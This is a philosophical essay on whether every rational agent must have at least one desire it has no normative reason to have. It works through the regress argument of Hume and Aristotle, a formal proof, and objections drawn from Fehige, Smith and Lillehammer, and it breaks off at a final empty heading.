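# Must every rational agent have at least one desire it has no reason to have?

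## What does it mean to have a reason for a desire?

Practical reason is the capacity to decide by reflection what to do, and philosophers who study it also ask what people have reason to want. People can easily give reasons for most everyday desires. A woman with an inflamed knee wants a certain medicine because she wants to be healthy, and she wants to be healthy at least partly because she wants to be free of pain. If asked why she wants to be free of pain, she may have no further answer. Some philosophers think everyone's answers run out somewhere in this way, and they therefore accept the thesis that every rational agent has at least one desire it has no reason to have.

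If every rational agent must have at least one desire it has no reason to have, then practical reason has a limit that further thinking could not remove. An agent could check her means against her ends, and her ends against one another, and she would still want something for no reason. If the thesis is false, a rational agent could in principle have a reason for every desire. "Reason", "rational" and "must" each have more than one sense in this debate, and these need to be distinguished before anyone can judge the thesis, because it is easy to accept it in one sense and think one has accepted it in another.

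### Desires

Philosophers use "desire" broadly, for cravings, long-term goals and mild preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about. If the patient wants the medicine and believes that the pharmacy on the corner stocks it, she will tend to go there, unless she wants something else more or the shop is shut. She need not feel anything at the time. She still wants to be healthy while she is absorbed in her work, and philosophers call a dormant desire like this a standing desire. The thesis covers standing desires too, because it concerns everything an agent wants, not only what is on its mind.

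The action-based theory has awkward cases. Dennis Stampe imagined a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and whose nerves then dispose him to serve that way, though he does not want to double-fault. Rival theories tie desire to pleasure, to the way a thing seems good, to attention, or to a kind of learning driven by reward. T. M. Scanlon's account bears most on the thesis. He holds that a person desires something if her attention keeps turning to considerations that seem to her to count in favour of it. Such desires come with apparent reasons. But a consideration can seem to count in favour of something when it does not, so even Scanlon's account leaves open whether the thesis is true.

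Desires also differ from beliefs in what philosophers, following Elizabeth Anscombe, call direction of fit. If the patient believes that her pain has gone when it has not, her belief is at fault and she should give it up. But nothing is wrong with her desire for the pain to be gone if it persists; her knee has to change. (Philosophers dispute how to put the metaphor in more literal terms.) A reason for a desire therefore cannot be evidence, as a reason for a belief usually is. Persson points out in *Primary and Secondary Reasons* that desires are not meant to be true, so nothing can support them by making their truth more likely.

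The patient's desire for the medicine is *derived*, meaning that she has it because its object is a means to, or a part of, something else she desires. The relation between the two objects need not be causal. For example, she may want a sound knee because having sound joints is part of being healthy. Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, gives the case of a king's second son who wants to become the legitimate heir. His elder brother's death would amount to his becoming heir rather than cause it.

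An *underived* desire is a desire for a thing for its own sake. Various authors call such desires intrinsic, final, basic or unmotivated. A desire can be both derived and underived, since the patient may want health for the relief it brings and also for itself. Whether a desire is underived depends on whether the person now wants the thing for its own sake, not on how the desire began. Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, imagines someone who has so often turned on a tap and enjoyed a cool drink that she now wants to turn on taps whether or not she gets a drink. Her desire began with thirst but no longer depends on it, so it is underived. Similarly, a patient who had taken tablets for years might come to want her evening tablet even when nothing hurts and she doesn't believe the tablet does any good.

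### Reasons

A *normative reason* is, in Scanlon's phrase, a consideration that "counts in favour of" an action or an attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) surveys attempts to explain this idea in more basic terms. Parfit thinks that all of them must fail, because "counts in favour of" just means "is a reason for". Most philosophers do agree that normative reasons are facts. The fact that a medicine reduces inflammation is a reason for the patient to take it and to want it. If the bottle holds sugar pills, she has no such reason, even if the label has convinced her that they are medicine.

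Reasons can also be outweighed. The medicine may cause nausea so bad that, on balance, she should not take it, but she still has some reason to want it. For the thesis, an *unsupported* desire is one for which the agent has no normative reason at all, not even a weak or outweighed one.

A *motivating reason* is a consideration on the basis of which someone acts or wants something. The patient wants the sugar pills because she thinks they will help her knee, so she has a motivating reason to want them but no normative one. Someone can also have a normative reason without a motivating one. In Parfit's example, a dangerous treatment would save a person's life, but she does not know this. She has a strong reason to take the treatment but cannot be motivated by it. A fact can also explain an attitude without being either kind of reason. Something in the patient's nervous system explains why she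 hates the sensation in her knee, but it does not count in favour of hating it, and she has never considered it. So a desire that nobody has a reason for can still have an ordinary cause.

Parfit also distinguishes two kinds of normative reasons for desires. An *object-given reason* to desire something comes from what that thing is like, including what it would lead to. A *state-given reason* comes from the benefits of having the desire, whatever its object is like. If looking forward to tomorrow's injection would help the patient sleep better tonight, the patient has a state-given reason to look forward to it, and would have that reason even if the injection were useless. A desire can have reasons of both kinds. In Parfit's example, we may want another person's suffering to end because its ending would be good and would let him enjoy life again, and our wanting it may also comfort him.

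You can have a reason to want to have a desire even when its object is not worth having. Persson discusses Roger Crisp's case of a demon who threatens you with severe pain unless you desire a saucer of mud. The threat gives you an excellent reason to want to have this desire, but it doesn't make the mud any more worth having. Philosophers dispute whether the threat is also a reason to desire the mud, and Persson thinks it is not.

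Hubin defines an *irrational* desire as one that is open to rational criticism. Some of that criticism is instrumental. For example, wanting to watch the late show every night may be irrational because it gets in the way of things the viewer cares about more. An *arational* desire is one that an agent has without a reason, and it need not be open to any criticism. (According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Reasons for Action*, Rosalind Hursthouse used the word in 1991 for a class of actions.) Suppose the medicine is a syrup and the patient dislikes the taste. Parfit holds that likings and dislikings of one's own present sensations are neither rational nor irrational, and that someone who enjoys the syrup is not making a mistake. He puts thirst, hunger and some desires to sleep in the same class. But he thinks a desire about future pain can be irrational, as it would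 be if the patient preferred the more painful of two treatments for its own sake and saw nothing else in its favor.

Parfit is a leading opponent of the idea that reasons come from desires, but he grants that people have many desires for which the nature of the object provides no reason. So if he disagrees with the thesis, he must think an agent could exist without such arational desires, even though humans have them.

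### Rational agents

A rational agent is a being that can deliberate about what to do and adjust its intentions in light of its conclusions. This capacity sometimes fails. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, a person keeps reading a mystery novel for another hour while judging that he ought to be working on a conference paper. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will. The patient who judges that she should take her medicine but leaves it in the cupboard is likewise being irrational about the medicine, though she is still a rational agent.

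"Rational" can also be a word of praise for using the capacity well. Some philosophers think rationality in this sense consists in coherence among a person's attitudes, while others think it consists in responding to reasons. Parfit takes the second view, but holds that it is enough to respond to *apparent* reasons, which are beliefs that would give us reasons if they were true. A desire can therefore be rational even when the person has no reason to have it. On Parfit's account, the patient is perfectly rational to want the sugar pills, because she would have good reason to want them if her belief about them were true.

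That possibility isn't enough to establish the thesis. Everyone has some false beliefs, so presumably everyone wants a few things they have no reason to want, but being an agent doesn't require being mistaken. The thesis has to hold even for an agent who knows all the relevant facts and never suffers a lapse of will.

### What the thesis claims

In full, the thesis is that, necessarily, every rational agent has at least one desire it has no normative reason to have. Nothing in it requires that the desire be the same for everyone. The patient's might be her desire to be free of pain, and her neighbour's might be for a football team to win. A much stronger claim is that there is some one desire which every rational agent has and has no reason to have. The difference is the one between "everyone has a mother" and "someone is everyone's mother", and logicians mark it by the order of the quantifiers.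 Write A(x) for "x is a rational agent", D(x, d) for "x has desire d", N(x, d) for "x has a normative reason to have d", and □ for "necessarily":

- The thesis: □∀x (A(x) → ∃d (D(x, d) ∧ ¬N(x, d)))
- The stronger claim: ∃d □∀x (A(x) → (D(x, d) ∧ ¬N(x, d)))

The stronger claim entails the thesis, but not the reverse. To establish the stronger claim, a philosopher would have to find a *constitutive desire*, one that a being must have to count as an agent at all, and then show that agents have no reason for it. (Two patients who each want their own pain to stop want different states of affairs, so they share a desire only in the sense that their desires are of the same type.) The thesis also doesn't require any particular unsupported desire to last. The patient could lose hers next year, as long as she then had another.

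"Must" in this question states a condition of agency: a being without an unsupported desire, one it has no reason to have, would not be a rational agent, much as a figure with four sides is not a triangle. "Must" could also be read as a demand of rationality, so that agents ought to have an unsupported desire and are open to criticism if they do not. An agent could fail to meet that demand and still be an agent. The two readings are easy to confuse, partly because some philosophers deliberately connect agency with the demands of rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kantian constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard hold that the principles of practical reason bind us because we commit ourselves to them in willing anything at all. Reading the thesis as a demand is odd, though, because if being rational is responding to reasons, it is hard to see how rationality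 could require a desire that there is no reason to have.

The phrase "no reason" causes the most trouble. On the main reading, it means that there is no normative reason to have the desire. It could also mean that the agent does not have the desire on the basis of any reason, or only that the desire is not based on a further desire. The patient's case shows how a desire can fit one of these readings without fitting another.

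| What she wants | Does a further desire lie behind it? | Does she want it on the basis of a reason? | Does she have a normative reason to want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The medicine | Yes, for health | Yes | Yes |
| The mislabelled sugar pills | Yes, for health | Yes, a mistaken one | No |
| The evening tablet, from habit alone | No | No | No |
| To be free of pain | No, we may suppose | Disputed | Disputed |

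In conversation, "why do you want that?" can be a question about any of the three columns, and "I just do" sounds like an answer in each case, which is probably why the readings get confused. The claim that every agent has some underived desire is also much less contentious than the thesis. Parfit himself writes that chains of instrumental desires "all end with some intrinsic desire". The thesis adds that at least one of these intrinsic desires is unsupported, and whether that follows depends on where normative reasons come from.

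On a *desire-based view*, often called Humean after the philosopher David Hume, all of an agent's normative reasons depend on the agent's desires. In a simple version, which Parfit states but rejects, the patient has a reason to take the medicine if and only if taking it might help to fulfil one of her present desires. In a more demanding version, she has a reason if and only if she would be motivated to take it if she knew the relevant facts and had deliberated. Reasons for having desires also depend on desires. Her desire for health can give her a reason to want the medicine, but a desire cannot be a reason for itself, so her desire to be free of pain would need support from some other desire. Hume asked why a man exercises, why he wants health, and why he hates pain, and thought it impossible to give any reason for hating pain.

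On a *value-based view*, normative reasons come from facts about what is good or worth wanting, whether or not the agent desires it. What the pain is like gives the patient a reason to want it gone, and she would have that reason even if she had somehow stopped caring. Philosophers who hold such views disagree about what is worth wanting, and about whether goodness itself gives us reasons. Parfit leans towards what Scanlon calls the buck-passing view, on which to say that something is good is just to imply that it has other features, such as being less painful, that give us reasons. In practice, value-based and desire-based views agree about a great deal, since most of what people want is in some way worth having, but they disagree about the patient's last answer. If a value-based view is right, she may want to be free of pain for its own sake, with no further desire behind it, and still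 have a reason, which is what the pain is like.

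## Does the regress of reasons prove that some desire has none?

### Hume and Aristotle on ultimate ends

In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, the first appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume imagines someone asking a man why he exercises, why he wants health and why he hates pain. The man has no answer to the last question. He says he wants health because sickness is painful, but he might also have said that he needs it for his job, and that he wants the job for the money and the money for the pleasure it buys. Hume thinks it would be absurd to ask for a reason beyond that. He concludes that every series of answers must stop, because there cannot be a "progress in infinitum" in which each thing is wanted for the sake of another.

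Hume's regress argument was the last of five against the view that reason alone is the source of morality, so he needed to show both that people want some things for their own sake and that reason cannot account for those desires. The impossibility of an endless series doesn't show that reason cannot account for them, because something may still count in favour of a desire that doesn't derive from another. Hume rules this out by assuming that a reason for wanting one thing must be another thing the person wants, and he doesn't defend the assumption in this passage.

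Aristotle had used a similar argument in the *Nicomachean Ethics* about two thousand years earlier. People make bridles for the sake of riding, he observed, and cavalrymen ride for the sake of victory. If people chose everything for the sake of something else, he wrote, the process would go on to infinity, and desire would be "empty and vain". He objects that an endless series would be pointless, which is a weaker claim than Hume's that it is impossible. He also overlooks the possibility that the series might go round in a circle.

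Even if every series of ends stops somewhere, they need not all stop at the same end. Aristotle does think that happiness is the chief good, but he introduces the single end as a hypothesis, and later in Book I he allows that there may be several final ends. More importantly for the thesis, he describes a final end as something "in itself worthy of pursuit", so on his view someone who wants happiness for its own sake wants something worth wanting. Aristotle and Hume agree that we eventually reach an end we don't want for the sake of anything else, but only Hume concludes that we have no reason to want it.

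### The proof

Consider all the desires that one agent has at one time. One desire *supports* another if having the first gives the agent a normative reason to have the second, in the way that the patient's desire for health supports her desire for the medicine. The argument then has four premises:

1. The agent has at least one desire.
2. Only a desire can give the agent a reason to have a desire.
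3. No desire supports itself, either directly or through a chain of other desires.
4. The agent has only finitely many desires.

It follows that the agent has at least one unsupported desire. Suppose instead that she has *n* desires and a reason for every one of them. Let d₁ be any of these desires. By premise (2), some desire d₂ supports d₁, some desire d₃ supports d₂, and so on. After *n* steps, the list d₁, d₂, …, dₙ₊₁ has *n* + 1 entries. She has only *n* desires, so at least one of them must appear twice. The part of the list between its two appearances is a chain through which that desire supports itself, which premise (3) rules out.

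Suppose the patient wants only three things: the medicine, her health, and to be free of pain. Her desire for health supports her desire for the medicine, and her desire to be free of pain supports her desire for health. By premise (2), anything that supports her desire to be free of pain must be one of these three desires. If that desire supported itself, it would do so directly. If the desire for health supported it, the two would support each other, and if the desire for the medicine supported it, all three would form a circle. Premise (3) excludes each of these, so she has no reason to want to be free of pain.

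A desire can have more than one reason. Hume's man may want to be healthy both because sickness hurts and because he needs to work, and these two chains of reasons end in different desires. But every chain ends, so every desire that has a reason ultimately depends on at least one that has none.

The argument needs all four premises. Without (1), a stone would be a counterexample, because it has no desires. Without (2), what the pain is like might give the patient a reason to want to be free of it. Without (3), she might want the medicine for the sake of her health, her health so that she can keep her job, and her job so that she can pay for the medicine. Without (4), she might want to be well on Tuesday so that she will be well on Wednesday, well on Wednesday so that she will be well on Thursday, and so on forever. Each of these cases is consistent with the other three premises, and none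 contains an unsupported desire. Since the thesis is about what is *necessarily* true of every rational agent, each premise also has to hold for every possible rational agent, not just for human beings.

The argument does not assume that a desire must have a reason in order to give one, which may seem suspicious. Hubin reports that many philosophers ask how satisfying a desire could make an action rational if the desire itself is irrational. A stricter critic might say that only a desire that has a reason can support another. But if we added that rule to the four premises, the patient's desire to be free of pain could no longer support her desire for health. Her desire for health would then have no reason and could not support her desire for the medicine, so she would have no reason to want anything.

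White argues in *Foundationalism and the Metaphysics of Practical Reasons* that fear of this kind of scepticism motivates much contemporary work on practical reasons. Philosophers have thought that unless some practical reason can stop the regress, there are no reasons for action. White thinks this has led them to make the questionable assumption that practical reasons get their force from the kind of thing they are. Someone who accepts the thesis and wants to avoid the scepticism has to say that certain desires give reasons even though the agent has no reason to have them. Hubin accepts this, and argues that an underived desire always counts in favour of actions that would satisfy it, provided that satisfying it is logically possible.

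### Could an agent have no desires?

Suppose a rational agent concludes that it should take the medicine and believes that the pharmacy stocks it. If the agent isn't even slightly disposed to go to the pharmacy, or to do anything else it believes would get it the medicine, it can hardly have formed an intention to take the medicine. If it is disposed to do any of these things, then on the action-based theory of desire it wants the medicine. The agent still wants the medicine while asleep, because standing desires count too.

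Contentment makes no difference either. The Stoic Epictetus advised people to want events to happen as they do happen. Someone who followed this advice perfectly would never have a frustrated desire, but she would still have many desires.

Fehige (2001) raises a harder case in *Instrumentalism*. He thinks a creature could believe that it had most reason to do something without having any tendency to do it. Perhaps it could, but if its conclusions never affected its intentions, it would lack half of the capacity that makes something a rational agent.

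Premise (1) is therefore true if desires are dispositions to act. This notion of desire is so undemanding that a woman who keeps a promise purely from duty, against all her inclinations, counts as wanting to keep it. Fehige rejects the notion for this purpose and says that it would fit robots and thermostats. On his account, desiring something means, roughly, that picturing it fully and vividly would please you, or at least please you more than picturing the opposite. A being without feelings would have no desires in this sense, even if it reasoned well and acted on its conclusions.

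If (1) is true because every agent has dispositions, while (2) is true because feelings are the source of reasons, then the proof uses "desire" in two senses and fails. Fehige's supporters could reply that a being without feelings would have no reasons, so its deliberation could not be correct or incorrect and it would not be a *rational* agent. But this reply uses "rational agent" more strictly than the thesis does. If (2) depends on an account like Fehige's, the proof applies only to agents that have feelings.

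### Could a chain of reasons be endless?

Hume does not explain why an endless progress is impossible. The obvious explanation is that people have finite minds, but a finite mind can have infinitely many desires if desires are dispositions. The patient would like her relief to last more than one day, more than two days, and so on for every number of days. She has never thought about most of these numbers, but she would choose accordingly if the question arose. So premise (4), as stated, is probably false even of human beings.

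Fortunately for the argument, a weaker premise is enough. The patient's infinitely many desires about the length of her relief do not form a long chain, because her desire to be free of pain supports each of them directly. What the proof has to exclude is an endless chain, meaning an infinite series of different desires in which each supports the one before. So premise (4) can become:

- (4*) No chain of support is endless.

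The proof then works for any number of desires. If the agent had no unsupported desire, we could start with any desire and keep moving to one that supports it, without end. Either some desire would eventually come up again, contrary to (3), or none would, contrary to (4*).

Is (4*) true? *Infinitists* believe that a series of reasons can go on for ever without repeating. Peter Klein has defended this view about reasons for belief, partly by arguing that a person needs only to have further reasons available, and need not have run through them all. An infinitist about desire could point to the patient who wants to be well each day so that she will be well the next. She would have a new answer each time someone asked her why. A short description of her state covers every day, and a finite mind could be in that state, much as a child can learn to count without memorising every number.

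But her case probably isn't an endless chain. She acts exactly like someone who wants to go on being well for ever, and on the action-based theory that is enough for her to want it. This one desire would then support each of the daily ones, and the chain would stop there unless something else supported that desire. A finite mind can have an endless series of desires only if something finite in it generates the series, and in the cases that come to mind, that seems to be a more general desire. An infinitist would need a case where something other than a more general desire generates the series.

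Another common complaint against infinitism is that no member of an endless series has a reason in the first place. If each person in a queue can pay only with money borrowed from the next, it is unclear where the money comes from. But people who accept the thesis already hold that a desire can give a reason without having one, so they cannot object that the later desires in the chain have nothing to pass on.

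Fehige's account suggests a better objection. On his account, only what a person wants for its own sake counts as desired in the sense that matters for reasons. A patient who wants each day's health *only* as a means to the next day's health doesn't desire any day's health in this sense. None of her desires about the coming days would then give her a reason for any other, and "empty and vain" would describe her well. This objection would apply even to an infinite mind, which might have an endless chain of desires without needing anything finite to generate it. Without Fehige's account, (4*) is plausible for finite agents but unproven for infinite ones. Every known agent is finite, so this possible exception does little to weaken the thesis.

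### Can only desires give reasons for desires?

Most of the dispute is about premise (2). In *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, Heathwood calls the source of practical reasons one of the most important disputes in the foundations of ethics. Between desire-based and value-based views he places hybrid views, on which some reasons come from desires and others from facts about value. T. M. Scanlon leans strongly toward the value-based side. He argues in the *Précis of what we owe to each other* (2003) that people almost never have a reason to act because the action would satisfy one of their desires. Both philosophers are discussing reasons for action, but someone who thinks that facts about value can give a person a reason to act will normally think that they can also give her a reason to want something.

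If (2) is false, the proof fails, but the thesis might still be true. To refute the thesis, an opponent would also need to show that an agent could have a reason for each of its desires.

Fehige defends the desire-based side. He defines instrumentalism as the doctrine that people can choose means more or less rationally, but that their ends cannot be more or less rational. He begins by asking what a desire would have to be like to give anyone a reason. If you came home with an early Rembrandt and somebody asked whether it was wise to buy it, it would be bizarre to answer that you had a tendency to buy it or that a gland in your brain caused you to, but not that you had set your heart on it. Fehige concludes that critics of desire-based views have often attacked the wrong notion of desire, because caring about something gives a person a reason and a mere tendency does not.

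Fehige's main argument starts from welfare, or how well a person's life goes. Sunshine does nothing for someone who is completely indifferent to it and to everything it brings, so he thinks a person's welfare must involve her getting something out of what happens. Pleasure is an obvious candidate, but it cannot be the only one. Connecting sleeping people to a pleasure machine would not do them a favour if they had vehemently refused it beforehand. Or suppose a writer struggles through her last months to finish a book that she wants people to read after her death. Fehige thinks you harm her if you throw away the typescript as soon as she dies, though she feels nothing. He concludes that getting what one wants is also part of welfare.

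Fehige then argues that people always want pleasure, among other things. Fully imagining a pleasant state involves being in that state, he says, so the imagining is itself pleasant, and on his account, finding it pleasant to imagine a state amounts to desiring it. He concludes that welfare consists entirely in the fulfilment of desires. Since it is irrational not to do what you believe is best for you, it is rational to do what you believe will best fulfil your desires.

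The step about pleasure is hard to believe, because someone who vividly imagines a warm bath doesn't usually get the pleasure of one. Fehige could answer that she has not imagined it fully, but then very few people have ever fully imagined a pleasure. More seriously, the argument would not establish (2) even if every step were sound. It would show that people have reason to pursue their own welfare, and that their welfare depends on their desires, but not that they have no other reasons. A value-based philosopher could accept all of it and add that the patient also has reason to want a stranger's pain to end, whether or not she cares about the stranger.

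Fehige supports the word "only" with the example of a man who knows that taking an aspirin would not fulfil any desire he has ever had or will have. Fehige thinks nobody could tell this man why he should take it. This seems right, but it does not favour a desire-based view over a value-based one. On Fehige's own account, people want pleasant states and want to avoid painful ones, so the man presumably has no headache for the aspirin to cure. If the tablet would do no good to anyone else either, value-based philosophers will agree that he has no reason to take it. A case that separated the two views would need someone who is in pain and does not want it to stop, and Fehige's definition of desire makes such a person hard to describe.

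Fehige also issues a challenge to find a case in which reason recommends a change of desire that does not promise more fulfilment of desires, and he considers several candidates. If a person lacks a desire only because she has failed to imagine something properly, or has one only because somebody drugged her, his definition already corrects for this. If she has grown up in dreary circumstances and learned to want very little, he suspects that her only reason to change would be that she would be better off, and being better off means having more of her desires fulfilled. This last reply relies on the conclusion of the welfare argument. Someone who thinks that friendship or knowledge would improve her life whether or not she wanted it will think that she has the kind of reason Fehige says he can't find.

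If Fehige is right, rational criticism cannot deprive an underived desire of its force. He thinks it would be presumptuous for a theory of rationality to rank stamp collecting above coin collecting. He extends the same tolerance to people who want to count blades of grass or drink paint, as long as they have fully pictured what they want and no other desire would be frustrated. But philosophers are still looking for grounds to criticise such desires. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) abandons his earlier account of what makes intrinsic desires open to reasoned criticism and looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

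Even on a desire-based view, a person can have a reason to have an underived desire. Hubin mentions John Stuart Mill's "paradox of happiness", which suggests that people who care above all about their own happiness do better if they also come to care about other things. Suppose the patient takes up gardening to be happier and comes to love it for itself. Her desire to garden is now underived, but her desire for happiness still supports it, because having it makes her happier. Fehige likewise thinks that a smoker can have reason to get rid of his desire for cigarettes. So when Hume's questioner has to stop, he may not have found a desire that the man has no reason to have. To find one, he would also have to ask whether the man has any reason to be someone who hates pain.

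Fehige's version of the view also does not fit premise (2) neatly. For simplicity, he lets an agent's past and future desires count alongside her present ones. What a woman will want at seventy might then give her a reason for everything she wants at forty, and the proof would show only that she has an unsupported desire at *some* point in her life. Fehige also thinks that Epictetus had a point, because people whose desires match the course of events have more of them fulfilled. That seems to give the patient a reason to want tomorrow's weather, whatever it turns out to be. The reason comes from the fact that this desire would be fulfilled if she had it, not from anything else she wants, which is close to the self-support that premise (3) forbids.

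## Can desires support one another, or themselves?

Premise (3) of the proof says that no desire supports itself, either directly or through a chain of other desires. This needs an argument specific to desires. The premise looks plausible because circular reasoning is plainly a fault in beliefs. If two newspapers print the same rumour and each has only the other as its source, their readers have no evidence that it is true. Desires are not meant to be true, so this objection does not carry over to a circle of desires.

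### A runner's two desires

A woman wants to be fit because being fit lets her run, and she wants to run because running keeps her fit. She is right about both effects. Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, states a norm that applies to her: if someone wants to do one thing, and believes she can do it by doing another, she ought to want to do the other. His example is a man who wants to buy a Picasso and believes that the painting in front of him is one, but doesn't want to buy it. Smith thinks this man is irrational in much the same way as someone who believes that *p*, and that if *p* then *q*, but doesn't believe that *q*. By this norm, the runner ought to want to run, given that she wants to be fit, and ought to want to be fit, given that she wants to run.

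A critic could point to the word "given". Smith says that such norms concern what a person ought to want given her other desires, which he distinguishes from what she ought to want *simpliciter*, or unconditionally. So perhaps the runner has no reason for either desire until she has an unconditional reason for one of them. But people who accept premise (2), that only a desire can give the agent a reason to have a desire, can't make this objection. On their view every reason for a desire is conditional on another desire, and the patient's reason to want her medicine is no better than the runner's reason to want to run.

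Suppose, then, that a reason for a desire is whatever shows that having it promotes another desire, in the sense of making it more likely that the agent will get the other thing she wants. Wanting to run gets the woman out of the house on wet mornings, and wanting to be fit makes her stretch and go to bed early, which keeps her able to run. Writing P(a | b) for the probability of *a* given *b*, we have:

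- P(she is fit | she wants to run) > P(she is fit | she does not want to run)
- P(she runs | she wants to be fit) > P(she runs | she does not want to be fit)

The first inequality gives her a reason to want to run, and the second gives her a reason to want to be fit. An agent who has only these two desires, or whose other desires all derive from them, has a reason for every desire she has. Since the thesis is about every possible rational agent, one such agent is enough to refute it in its strict form.

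The agent in this example can enjoy running and like being fit, and each desire will still promote the other. If she has a third desire, for the combination of running and fitness, she has a reason for that desire too, because it also gets her out of the house. Someone might doubt that there could be such an agent if they assumed, as the example doesn't require, that she wanted to run *only* in order to be fit, and to be fit *only* in order to run. Aristotle's phrase "empty and vain" would then apply to her, and on Fehige's account she wouldn't really desire either. She would also be hard to tell apart from someone who wanted the combination for its own sake.

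Without premise (3), the proof still shows that if no chain of support is endless, any agent with desires has either a desire with no support or a closed group of desires. In a closed group, each desire supports all the others, at least through a chain, and no desire outside the group supports any of them. To show this, we start with any of the agent's desires. If a second desire supports it, directly or through a chain, and it doesn't support the second in return, we move to the second and repeat. We can never come back to a desire we have left, because it would then support the ones we moved to. Since no chain is endless, we must eventually stop, either at a desire with no support or at one that supports everything that supports it. In the latter case, that desire and its supporters form a closed group.

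So every agent has either an unsupported desire or a closed group of desires. The runner can say why she wants to run and why she wants to be fit, but if someone asks why she should care about either, she can only cite one desire to support the other. Each desire still has a reason, and the pair is not a further desire that needs one. But if she had never cared about running or fitness, none of her other desires would have given her a reason to start caring about either. People interested in the thesis for what it shows about the limits of practical reason may find this weaker claim nearly as interesting as the original.

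If promotion is enough for a reason, an underived desire can also gain a reason from another desire, as the patient's love of gardening did from her desire for happiness. A second runner, who loves the sport for its own sake but also wants to be healthy, has a reason to love it as long as it is good for her health. If her knees wear out and running begins to harm her, she may love it as much as before, but she will no longer have this reason to. Similarly, a football fan may have a reason to be devoted to his team because it brings him company that he wants. If a person has hundreds of desires, most of them probably promote at least one other a little. On this definition, then, the thesis may be false of many ordinary people as well as imaginary runners, which might suggest that the definition is too broad.

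### Support from the whole set

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argues that a person's desires taken together can support an underived desire. Suppose someone wants to run in the hills, swim in the sea and cycle through the winter, each for its own sake, and has never thought of these desires as connected. On reflection, she may find that they make better sense if she also wants, for its own sake, to test herself outdoors. Adding this general desire makes the whole set more unified, and Smith thinks this can justify her in having it. The general desire in turn helps to justify the particular ones. She may also have to give up an underived desire that fits badly with the rest.

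Lillehammer (2000), in *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons*, compares Smith's account with two others. Bernard Williams held that a person's reasons depend on the desires she would have if she knew the relevant facts and vividly imagined what she wanted. Gilbert Harman described sound deliberation as making one's existing beliefs and desires as unified and coherent as possible. Smith adds a demand for coherence to Williams's account and drops the demand for imagination. Someone might therefore deliberate as Williams recommends and remain unmoved by a consideration that would have moved her if she had deliberated as Smith recommends, and Smith, unlike Williams, could criticise her for this.

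If Smith is right, premise (3) is false on a large scale. The desire to swim helps to unify the set that justifies the desire to cycle, and the desire to cycle does the same for the desire to swim. An agent whose desires were perfectly unified would have a reason for each of them. (When Smith later gave up this account, he kept the view that what is valuable depends on what people would want under suitable conditions.)

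But the desires an agent ends up with seem to depend on where she starts. Lillehammer points out that the process Smith describes is the same for everyone and includes learning all the relevant facts. If two people go through it and still want different things, the difference can only come from their initial psychological states, including their initial desires. For example, a man who starts out wanting to lie in bed, avoid stairs and have his meals brought to him could unify these desires under a general love of ease. His desires might be as coherent as the swimmer's. Each could cite the rest of their desires in support of any one, but coherence would give neither a reason to switch to the other's set.

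Lillehammer makes this point to classify Smith's view, and it isn't his main criticism of it. Smith also has a reply. He thinks there are moral reasons only if rational deliberation would lead everyone to the same desires, and not by accident. If it would, the lover of ease and the swimmer would end up agreeing, at least about moral matters, whatever desires they started with. But coherence alone gives us little reason to expect this. Two sets of desires can be equally unified without sharing any members, so if everyone would converge on one set, something about its contents must favour it over the others.

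Lillehammer's main criticism concerns the standard of good deliberation. If making one's desires coherent counts as good deliberation only for people who want to deliberate that way, then any principle someone wanted to follow would be sound. That would include the principle of acting only on false beliefs, which nobody can follow without having true beliefs about which of her beliefs are false. A principle can't be counted as sound just because following it gets a person what she wants, since she might also get what she wants by misapplying a principle. But if the standard applies to people whatever they want, then they have a reason, independent of their desires, to deliberate in one way rather than another. Since deliberating is something people do, Lillehammer concludes that at least one reason for action doesn't depend on desire.

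This should worry anyone who hopes to keep premise (2) while giving up premise (3). Their best reply is that coherence is a requirement and not a reason, much as the laws of logic determine which beliefs are consistent without being evidence for any of them. That may be right, but a person can also make her desires coherent by dropping those that don't fit with the rest. If coherence is only a requirement on the whole set, it doesn't yet count in favour of any particular desire, and the swimmer may still have no reason to want to swim.

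### Desires that support themselves

The smallest possible circle contains one desire. Suppose a woman wants an old forest to survive. Her desire makes her more likely to act, for example by objecting when a company applies to fell the trees, and so makes the forest more likely to survive. The desire therefore seems to give her a practical reason to have that same desire, because having it helps to bring about what she wants.

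Not every desire can support itself in this way. A thirsty hiker, for example, like most people, wants to drink if she is thirsty and doesn't mind whether she drinks when she isn't. If a harmless pill took away her thirst, she would be less likely to drink, but she wouldn't miss out on anything her thirst made her want. She may still have a reason to stay thirsty, since people who never feel thirst tend to become dehydrated, but that reason comes from her desire to be healthy. Other appetites work similarly. What an appetite makes a person want is conditional on her having that appetite, so the appetite itself gives her no reason to keep it.

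The woman's desire about the forest has no such condition. She wants the forest to survive whether or not she goes on caring about it, so her desire also covers future and counterfactual situations in which she doesn't care. She would have a reason to refuse a pill that would make her indifferent to the forest, because after taking it she would no longer object to the felling.

To support itself, a desire must also make the desired outcome more likely. The football fan may want his team to win no matter what he later wants, but if he only watches the matches on television, his desire doesn't make a win more likely. Some desires even make their own satisfaction less likely. An insomniac's strong desire to fall asleep may keep her awake. If it does, the desire gives her some reason to get rid of it. So whether the woman's desire supports itself depends partly on how much she can do for the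 forest.

These limits leave room for a counterexample to the thesis. Imagine an agent who can protect a forest and whose only underived desire is for the forest to survive, whatever the agent comes to want. All its other desires are for means to that end. The underived desire supports both itself and the others, so the agent has a reason for every desire. Human beings are not like this, since they have appetites, but other desires may support even a human appetite. For example, a person who wants to defend the forest needs to drink to keep defending it.

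Someone who wants the forest to survive whatever she comes to want is moved to protect it regardless of whether she will go on wanting to. Her desire partly resembles the demands that seem to apply to us whether or not we feel like meeting them. This matters because the apparent lack of any such desire is one motive for thinking that practical reason must be separate from desire. But a demand of reason would apply to everyone, including a logger who has never cared about the forest, and the woman's desire gives the logger no reason to start caring.

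### Reasons to want, and reasons to want to want

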